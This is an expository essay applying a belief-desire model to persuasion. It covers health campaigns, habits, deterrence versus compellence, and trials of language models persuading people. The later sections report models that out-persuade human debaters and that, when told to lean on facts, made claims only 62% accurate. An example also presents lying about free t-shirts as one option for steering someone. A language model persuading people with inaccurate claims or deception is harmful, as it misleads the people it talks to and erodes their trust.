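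Stopping for good also takes longer than stopping once. Anne's friend has to keep her from the post office on a single morning, while someone who gives up smoking has to resist every urge. A smoker who feels ten urges a day and has a 0.98 chance of resisting each, independently of the others, has about a 24% chance (0.98⁷⁰) of going a week without a cigarette. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the seat belt campaigns did best, and people have to fasten a seat belt on every trip.

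An earlier analysis of 48 American campaigns, *U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (Snyder and Hamilton, 2000), found larger effects when a campaign told people something new. This one result does fit the model, because repeating what everyone knows cannot supply a missing belief.

### Doing more and doing less

Later syntheses compare attempts to increase one behaviour with attempts to reduce another. Several concern "implementation intentions", plans that tie a response to a particular situation, such as "When I go to a restaurant, I will order a salad instead of chips". *Do implementation intentions help to eat a healthy diet?* (Adriaanse and colleagues, 2011) combines 23 studies of such plans. A larger synthesis, *What makes implementation intention interventions effective for promoting healthy eating behaviours?* (2019), covers 70 interventions with 9,689 people.

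Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison*, collected 79 trials in which people learned how they compared with others, for example in how much electricity they used. Albarracín, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Action and inaction in multi-behaviour recommendations*, studied programmes that gave people several pieces of advice about diet, exercise and smoking. The advice in some programmes was mainly to do more of something, such as walking or eating fruit, and in others it was mainly to do less of something.

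The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Synthesis | Doing more | Doing less |
|---|---|---|
| Adriaanse and colleagues, plans for eating | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| The 2019 synthesis, plans for eating | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Hoppen and colleagues, compared with another intervention | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Albarracín and colleagues, all programmes | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Albarracín and colleagues, programmes that covered smoking | 0.36 | 0.26 |

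Most of these comparisons favour doing more, but each has weaknesses. Adriaanse and colleagues warn that poor control conditions may have inflated some of the effects on healthy eating. The trials of reducing a behaviour that Hoppen and colleagues collected often concerned water or electricity use, which nobody can give up altogether. Correcting for possible unpublished studies lowered their two averages to 0.19 and 0.04, and the second was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hoppen and colleagues also left out two trials on preventing drinking on a future occasion, partly because some participants did not drink anyway. Those trials came closest to testing whether a behaviour can be prevented before it happens.

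The programmes that mainly told people to do less are the main exception. Albarracín and colleagues had not predicted this result, but they suggest that holding back in one way may make it easier to hold back in others, so that someone who cuts down on fat finds it easier to cut down on sugar. That explanation does not depend on how many beliefs and desires an action requires. The outcome was also an average that included clinical measures such as weight and blood pressure. If eating less takes off more weight than exercising does, programmes that advise eating less will look better even if people follow both kinds of advice equally well. Nobody assigned the balance of advice at random, and of the programmes that covered smoking, only ten mainly told people to do more.

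*Reducing fat intake using implementation intentions* (Vilà, Carrero and Redondo, 2017) reports contrary evidence about eating plans. It found an average effect of 0.49 across 12 studies of eating less fat, about as large as the effect Adriaanse and colleagues found for healthy food. Individual effects ranged from 0.05, in by far the largest study, to 1.12, and half the studies had an effect below 0.4. Five of the studies were correlational.

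Even if plans reliably worked better for doing more of something than for doing less, that would not count against the model. Someone who plans to eat fewer crisps still believes that crisps taste good and still wants them. Both conditions that the model requires for an action are therefore still in place, and the person has to hold back anyway. A fair test of prevention would remove one of these conditions, perhaps by making the crisps taste bad.

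Plans to start a behaviour are also hard to separate from plans to stop one. Someone who plans to order salad instead of chips intends to eat more of one and less of the other, so a researcher could count the plan as either kind. Programmes to stop smoking that recommend nicotine replacement also ask the smoker to start one thing in order to stop another.

### When the desire has gone but the action continues

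Habits are the hardest case for the belief–desire model, because removing the desire may not stop the action. In an experiment published in 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness. Rats that had pressed the lever 100 times before the illness now pressed it less, but those that had pressed it 500 times carried on much as before, even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

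In a 2011 study, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people in a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they disliked it. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a meeting room, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. The same happened in the cinema when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

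Mackie's way of writing down causes can accommodate this. Let B and D stand for the belief and desire as before, C for a familiar cue such as a cinema seat, and H for a habit of responding to it. The action then occurs if

(B AND D) OR (C AND H).

Making the popcorn stale removes the desire to eat it (D), but the cue and the habit are still enough to make people eat. Moving them to the meeting room removes the cue (C), but they will still eat fresh popcorn there because they want it. Preventing the action therefore takes two changes, where the original rule would have required one. Neither a cue nor a habit is a belief or a desire, although a persuader may be able to change the cue.

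It is unclear how often human behaviour works like this. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which giving people more practice failed to make their responses more habitual. A few days in a laboratory may be too short to create a habit like eating popcorn, but the failures mean the results from rats may not transfer easily to people. Evidence from ordinary life is consistent with the popcorn findings. In the experiments Webb and Sheeran collected, strengthening people's intentions changed their behaviour less when circumstances favoured habits.

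A persuader who overlooks habit will choose the wrong remedy, so it matters whether people consider habit when they judge others' behaviour. Theories of mind usually assume that people see others as rational planners. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, asked whether people also have a theory of habit. They define habit as control by past reinforcement rather than by planning. In a series of studies, people's judgements about others were sensitive to the factors that make behaviour more habitual or more planned.

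That finding is about explaining behaviour rather than changing it. A version of the story about the monkey and the grapes could test whether people also allow for habit when they choose how to intervene. If the monkey had climbed onto the same chair every morning for a year, participants who allow for habit should doubt that taking the grapes away would keep it off, and be more confident that moving the chair would.

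### Deterring and compelling

The claim that preventing behaviour is easier than producing it also appears in the study of international conflict. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which uses a threat to make an opponent act. He thought compellence was usually harder.

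One reason is who has to move first. A state that wants to deter an invasion can station troops on the border and wait, and nothing happens unless the opponent attacks. A state that wants to compel an opponent to withdraw usually has to start something unpleasant, such as a blockade, and keep it up until the opponent withdraws.

Compellence also needs a deadline. A threat against crossing a line can stand for decades without one, but an opponent told to withdraw would have no reason to do so today, and could agree but never act. The deadline must leave the opponent enough time to comply.

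A government also loses more face by pulling its army out after an ultimatum than by not invading, because it has visibly backed down and can't say that it never meant to invade. A government told to withdraw may also worry that giving way will invite further demands, so the threatening state has to make clear how much it wants and that it will then demand no more.

None of these reasons concerns how many mental states an action requires. The belief–desire model gives no reason to expect a difference between deterring and compelling, because a threat depends on belief and desire in the same way in both cases.

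Schelling's asymmetry can arise anyway, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a state would gain 5 by invading some land. If it instead had to give up land it already holds, it would lose 8, made up of 5 for the land and 3 for the loss of face. In each case it faces a threatened penalty of 12, which it thinks has a 0.5 chance of being carried out, so the expected penalty is 6. That is more than the state would gain by invading but less than it would lose by withdrawing, so the threat deters the invasion but doesn't compel the withdrawal. The state believes the threat and fears the penalty to the same degree in both cases.

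The two arguments conflict in some cases. In the belief–desire model, stopping an action under way is a kind of prevention, so removing one condition should be enough. Schelling observed that a threat meant to make opponents stop what they are already doing is somewhat like compellence, because they have to change course in public. If keeping people from starting something proved easier than making them stop, that would support Schelling's reasons better than the model's.

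The difference between deterrence and compellence has proved hard to measure. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett (1984) examined 54 attempts between 1900 and 1980 to deter an attack on a third country, and judged 57% of them successful. Todd Sechser (2011) compiled 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, of which about 41% succeeded. The higher rate for deterrence fits Schelling's prediction, but the two studies cover different periods and kinds of dispute and use different definitions of success.

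Scholars also dispute how the cases were coded. In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined Huth and Russett's cases and argued that most were not attempts at deterrence. Huth and Russett defended their choices the same year. To say that deterrence worked, a historian has to show that the opponent was going to attack, but governments that hold back seldom leave proof of what they had intended.

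Selection also makes it harder to compare deterrence with compellence. Lists of crises leave out the most successful deterrence, where the opponent never seriously considers attacking, so deterrence looks less successful than it is. States may also avoid compellent threats they expect to fail, which would make compellence look more successful than it would if they issued such threats at random.

Seat belt campaigns suggest that the obstacles Schelling described matter more than whether a threat is meant to start or stop a behaviour. A warning about roadblocks is a compellent threat, since drivers must act or pay a fine, and the campaigns with such warnings had the largest effects of all. Compelling drivers to buckle up is easy because the usual obstacles are missing. Drivers lose almost no face by complying, the deadline is the start of the trip, and they know exactly what will satisfy the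 police.

### Which actions are easy to prevent

Preventing a behaviour is often unnecessary, because most people lack a belief or desire that it requires. It is harder to reach the few who would otherwise start and to keep them from starting later, when a friend may supply the missing belief or desire. Researchers seldom follow people long enough to learn whether they start. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* (Akca Sumengen, Adekeye and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that measured whether young people felt susceptible to vaping or intended to vape, which are signs of what they might do later.

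The model should work best for an action that someone is about to take for a single reason. A sign on a locked post office turns away nearly everyone who came to send a parcel, but nobody tests such cases in trials. Health campaigns have to deal with the behaviours that remain after ordinary information has had its effect. People who still smoke after decades of warnings are mostly people whom warnings do not stop. The poor results of anti-smoking campaigns are therefore weak evidence of how easily a new fact stops an action in general.

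A person is harder to stop when they have several reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. Someone may smoke to relieve a craving, to take a break from work and to have company outside. A penalty counts against smoking whatever the reason for it, so these reasons don't have to be defeated one at a time. Motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing, also gives the person something to weigh against all their reasons for the behaviour. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (2018) examined 155 comparisons from earlier meta-analyses and rated none of them as high-quality evidence and 27 as moderate. Most of those 27 concerned stopping an unhealthy behaviour, so they offer little basis for comparing stopping with starting.

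Someone acting out of habit may already have the beliefs and desires a persuader would try to instil. A note on the dashboard would help a driver who habitually turns towards the old office more than another reminder of the new address the night before.

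## How a persuader could use the model to choose a strategy

Suppose Ruth wants her father to have his hearing tested, and also wants him to stop climbing a ladder to clear his gutters. She can use the belief–desire model to plan what to do about both, in five steps:

1. State the action she wants or doesn't want, precisely enough to tell whether it has happened.
2. Find the belief and the desire behind it.
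3. To produce the action, work out which of them her father lacks. To prevent it, work out which would be easier to remove, and whether he has other reasons to act.
4. List things she could say or do to make that change.
5. Compare their chances of success, their costs and their side effects.

Her father would go for the test if he wanted to follow the conversation at dinner and believed that a hearing aid would let him. He probably has the desire, since he often complains about missing the jokes. But he lacks the belief. He thinks hearing aids only make everything louder, because his brother's did in the 1990s.

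The table compares three things Ruth could do, assuming his going is worth 100 to her. The last column is the chance of success times 100, minus the cost and the harm. The numbers in both examples are made up.

| Option | Chance of success | Cost to Ruth | Harm to her father | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send him an article about modern hearing aids | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Take him to lunch with a friend who wears one | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
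| Tell him the family is tired of repeating everything | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | 4 |

Complaining about the repetition would mostly strengthen a desire he already has, and it might hurt him. Lunch may also work better than the article because it is less direct. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) hypothesizes that direct strategies suit people who are forming a new belief, while indirect ones may work better when a message contradicts what people already believe. An article tells her father that he is wrong, whereas at lunch he can notice it for himself.

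The ladder example is a case of prevention. He climbs the ladder because he wants clear gutters and believes that climbing will clear them. Suppose stopping him is worth 200 to Ruth. She could warn him that he might fall, which costs her 1 but has only a 0.2 chance of working, because he has climbed ladders all his life. Or she could pay someone to clear the gutters, which costs 40 and has a 0.9 chance of working. He might still climb because he also likes to show that he can do the job. The warning has an expected value of 39, and paying someone has an expected value of 140.

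Ruth can do better by warning her father first and hiring someone only if he ignores her. Her chance of success is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, her average cost is 1 + 0.8 × 40 = 33, and the expected value is 151. But if the warning annoys him so much that the gutter cleaner's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the expected value of this plan drops to 119, and she should hire someone without warning him.

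Ruth has to guess these chances, and what she knows about her father is a better guide than a general ranking such as the one by Albarracín and colleagues. Even the order of that ranking is uncertain, because *Behavioral Change Dynamics* (2024), apparently a draft of the same review, puts general skills fifth from the bottom instead of second.

### Searching for something to say

Listing the options is hard. Ho and colleagues point out that planners usually want an outcome that would otherwise be unlikely, so they have to imagine many actions to find one that works, and keep the promising ones in mind while comparing them. For example, to get Harold to the food truck, Grace could put the truck on the evening news, send Harold's grandmother to the south lot, make the north lot dangerous, or say that the truck has gone bankrupt.

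Abstraction makes the search for a strategy manageable. The description "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out which dish he likes, whether he craves it or merely prefers it to the alternatives, and what he thinks of the service. Grace can then treat all ways of ending this desire as equivalent, and decide whether to change it before working out how. Ho and colleagues draw support from programs that play video games, which can plan only a few steps ahead if their model of the game is too detailed. One successful program, MuZero, learns a model that keeps only what matters for choosing good moves.

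The model also separates beliefs from desires, so Grace can work on one at a time. Suppose she needs to change both, and can think of 20 ways to change the belief and 20 ways to change the desire. There are 400 possible pairs, but if she can choose each one separately, she has only 40 options to consider. This shortcut fails when one choice affects how well the other works. For instance, if Grace offers Harold money to go to the south lot, he may become suspicious of what she tells him about the truck.

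Abstraction can also hide how strong a desire is, which matters under the p × v rule. If Harold only slightly prefers Lebanese food to a sandwich from the canteen, Grace could tell him exactly where the truck is and he still might not walk that far.

People also search selectively. Ho and colleagues suggest that options come to mind more easily if they have been valuable or common in the past, and that people then discard those that don't suit the circumstances. This second step, pruning, matters when Grace wants to send Harold to the truck without letting Luke know where it is. Luke would hear if she told Harold the truth out loud, so she should discard that obvious option at once instead of considering different ways to phrase it.

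| Option | Gets Harold to the truck | Keeps Luke from finding out | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say aloud where the truck is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Urge Harold to use the south door | No | Yes | Yes |
| Announce free t-shirts in the south lot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass Harold a note | Yes | Yes, unless Luke reads it | Yes |

In the solution that Ho and colleagues develop, Grace lies to Harold about t-shirts. He may look for one before he notices the truck. Ho and colleagues add that his opinion of Grace afterwards will depend on whether he accepts that she meant to help.

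A persuader who rules out deception, perhaps because it is manipulative on Noggle's account, has fewer options. Grace could still use the note, which Ho and colleagues mention in passing, or drop a hint if Harold is likely to understand it. But if Luke is watching and Harold is slow to take hints, her only honest options may be to let Luke find out or let Harold miss his lunch.

### When to ask first

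A persuader who doesn't know what the target lacks can guess or ask. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the target lacks only the belief and a 0.4 chance that the target lacks only the desire. One message supplies the belief and another supplies the desire, and only the matching message works. Let m be the cost of sending a message and q the cost of asking a question. Assume the target answers truthfully.

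| Plan | Chance of success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send only the message about the belief | 0.6 | m |
| Ask, then send the matching message | 1 | m + q |
| Send both messages | 1 | 2m |
| Send the message about the belief, then the other if it fails | 1 | 1.4m |

Asking raises the chance of success from 60% to 100%, but so does sending both messages, so there is no point in asking if messages cost nothing. If they do cost something, asking is better than sending both when a question costs less than a message. A persuader who can see whether the first message worked will need the second only 40% of the time, so asking is then worthwhile only if q is less than 0.4m.

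The case for asking is much stronger if the wrong message can backfire. Suppose a message that doesn't match has a 50% chance of putting the target off permanently. Sending both messages then succeeds only 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because every target gets one that doesn't match. Sending them one at a time succeeds 80% of the time, and asking still succeeds every time. Messages can also backfire in MindGames, which Moore and colleagues designed so that a target who learns everything chooses the wrong proposal.

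Asking targets what they lack helps less when most of them lack the same thing. If 95% of targets lacked the belief, a persuader who sent everyone the message about the belief would fail with only 5%, so asking first could raise the success rate by at most five percentage points.

The answer also has to be accurate. If it is right with probability r, regardless of what the target lacks, a persuader who acts on it succeeds with probability r. In the original example, that is an improvement only if r is above 0.6. The answer may be wrong because people don't know what is stopping them or don't want to say. A persuader who guesses from someone's age or job instead of asking may do no better than one who sends everyone the same message.

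### Matching a message to a motive

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants in total, on whether messages work better when they fit people's motives. For example, a charity might tell people who want to make contacts that volunteering is a good way to meet others, and tell altruistic people how much it helps society. The experiments compared messages that fitted people's motives with other messages, which were usually also meant to persuade.

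A charity can recruit volunteers by changing their beliefs without changing their desires. For example, it can tell people who want to make contacts that volunteering is a way to do so. It has to know what people want in order to choose which belief to give them.

Matched messages were more persuasive on average (r = 0.20). A person who got a matched message would be more persuaded than a person who got the comparison message about 61% of the time. Earlier reviews of messages matched to other things, such as people's age or how risky they think something is, mostly found an advantage below r = 0.10.

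The size of the advantage depended on the comparison message.

| Comparison message | Advantage of the matched message (r) |
|---|---|
| Conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 |
| Neither fits nor conflicts with them | 0.19 |
| Is the same for everyone | 0.17 |

This pattern suggests that matching helps partly because it avoids messages that put people off. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues treat the pattern as preliminary because it comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

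Matching had only a slightly larger advantage when researchers measured each person's motives (0.17) than when they inferred them from something else, such as nationality (0.14), and the difference is not statistically significant. The advantage was largest (0.22) when researchers created the motive, for instance by having people do a task that brought it to mind, but a persuader outside the laboratory can seldom do that.

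The results also varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that in about one case in ten, the matched message does noticeably worse than the other one (an effect of −0.20 or worse). Matching also had larger effects when messages promoted something than when they discouraged it. This is only indirect evidence about whether preventing an action is easier than producing one, because it concerns how much matching adds to a message.

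Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder separated the benefit of a match from the harm of a conflict in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (2025). In their first experiment, 689 Americans imagined visiting a recycling centre that wanted volunteers, and read about some drawbacks of working there. People who read only about general drawbacks rated volunteering 5.52 out of 7. The rating fell to 4.67 among those who read about a drawback that threatened one of their less important motives for volunteering, such as learning something, and to 4.23 when it threatened one of their main motives. Some of the specific drawbacks, such as a supervisor who might give volunteers inaccurate information, could put anyone off, so the difference between 4.67 and 4.23 is better evidence than the drop from 5.52 that conflict with a person's motives does harm.

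In the second experiment, 1,101 Americans saw one of three advertisements for an invented crime-reduction charity. One described liberal goals, such as educating people with criminal records, one described conservative goals, such as setting up neighbourhood watch groups, and one was politically neutral. Compared with the neutral advertisement, the conservative one lowered moderate liberals' opinion of the charity by an estimated 1.05 standard deviations, while the liberal one raised it by only 0.07. For most of the political spectrum, the neutral advertisement did at least as well as the one that matched people's politics.

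By a rough calculation from the study's regression results, the liberal advertisement lowers the opinion of someone equally far to the conservative side by about 0.6. If the target must be one or the other, a persuader would need to be about 90% sure that the target is liberal before the gain of 0.07 over the neutral advertisement outweighs the risk of losing 0.6. Ordinary mismatches probably do less harm, because these advertisements explicitly described the charity's goals as liberal or conservative in a country where politics is highly polarised.

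### Personalised messages from language models

Language models can write a different message for every person at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring political messages to individual readers makes them more persuasive in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They assigned 8,587 Americans to read either no message or a message of about 200 words from GPT-4 on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages using between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, and wrote others using false facts or none.

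| What GPT-4 knew about the reader | Average rise in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.20 |
| True facts | 4.83 |
| False facts | 3.12 |

Messages based on false facts did significantly worse than those based on no facts, while messages based on true facts did not differ significantly from either. This again suggests that a mismatch does more harm than a match does good. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not help.

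Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument on these issues may be the same for every reader, or that GPT-4 may have oversimplified or misjudged what different groups think. A persuader can also infer little from someone's age and party about which belief or desire that person lacks. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they do not consider personalisation ineffective and that they expect other experiments to find benefits.

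Some studies suggest that tailored messages are more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones, including how much they were willing to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

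*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations in two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants read six appeals for charities and could give away a bonus of ten cents. Some appeals suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited a different kind of person, and some were generic. One experiment found a benefit from personalising the appeals, and the other found a penalty for personalising them wrongly. With only ten cents at stake, neither result shows much about larger donations.

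The largest trial came closer to asking people first. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Others were trained on such explanations and demographic data. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. However, the models without this information could still learn some of the same things from what people said in the conversation.

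Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more. Opinions changed by an average of 10.60 points with this prompt, compared with 8.34 points when the prompt simply asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for "deep canvassing", which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers, did worse than the simple prompt, as did prompts for appealing to people's moral values.

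This is roughly what we would expect from the calculation about asking. When prompted to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. Making 25 claims is like sending every message at once. If each claim takes almost no effort to make and irrelevant ones do little harm, the model can make them all without finding out which one matters to the person. But only 62% of its claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts, so a persuader who wants to be honest would have to check them.

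A later trial directly tested whether quantity explained the models' success. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. In the next experiment, the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them, and a group of models that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a person did no better than the debaters.

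### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

Most of these trials measured opinions, and a strategy that changes opinions may not be the best way to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about something else.

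The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose from all the techniques raised it by 23.7. A strategy's effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing, although a moderate correlation would be hard to detect with only eight strategies.

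People's existing views may explain much of the difference. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Supporters presumably already had most of the relevant beliefs and desires, and needed a reason or an opportunity to act now. Knowing whether someone already agrees is therefore useful to a persuader, who can find out with one question.

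But choosing the right strategy mattered less than having the conversation at all. Even the worst strategy raised signing by more than 15 points, and the best did 7.5 points better than that. The participants were paid to talk to the model, whereas a campaign would first have to get people's attention, which Hackenburg and colleagues think may be the main obstacle.

### When a detailed model is worth its cost

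Asking people questions can lose their attention. Suppose a charity's general message would persuade 600 out of 1,000 people. A questionnaire would let the charity match the message to each person and persuade 65% of those who finish, but one person in ten gives up partway. If those people leave, the charity persuades only 585 of the remaining 900. If it can still send them the general message, it persuades another 60, for a total of 645. The questionnaire is then worthwhile if the 45 extra supporters are worth more than the cost of running it.

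A good general argument is likely to work as well as a tailored one when most people lack the same belief, or when the persuader can make many points with little effort and the irrelevant ones do no harm. Men in Riyadh did not need tailored messages, because most of them had made the same mistake about their neighbours. A language model discussing politics with a paid participant can keep supplying facts without tailoring them.

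Ruth, by contrast, may get only one chance to talk to her father about his hearing, and a clumsy remark about his age could end the conversation. She can also ask him what puts him off, which takes a minute and will probably get a useful answer. If he says he is worried about the price, she was wrong about what he lacks, and lunch with her friend would not have helped.

Asking people what would change their minds should be more valuable when a persuader can say less. The trial that made models write briefly did not test this. Researchers could test it by giving only some of the models a person's answer and varying how much each model may write. If the calculation is right, the answer should help a model more when it can make only one or two points than when it can make 25.
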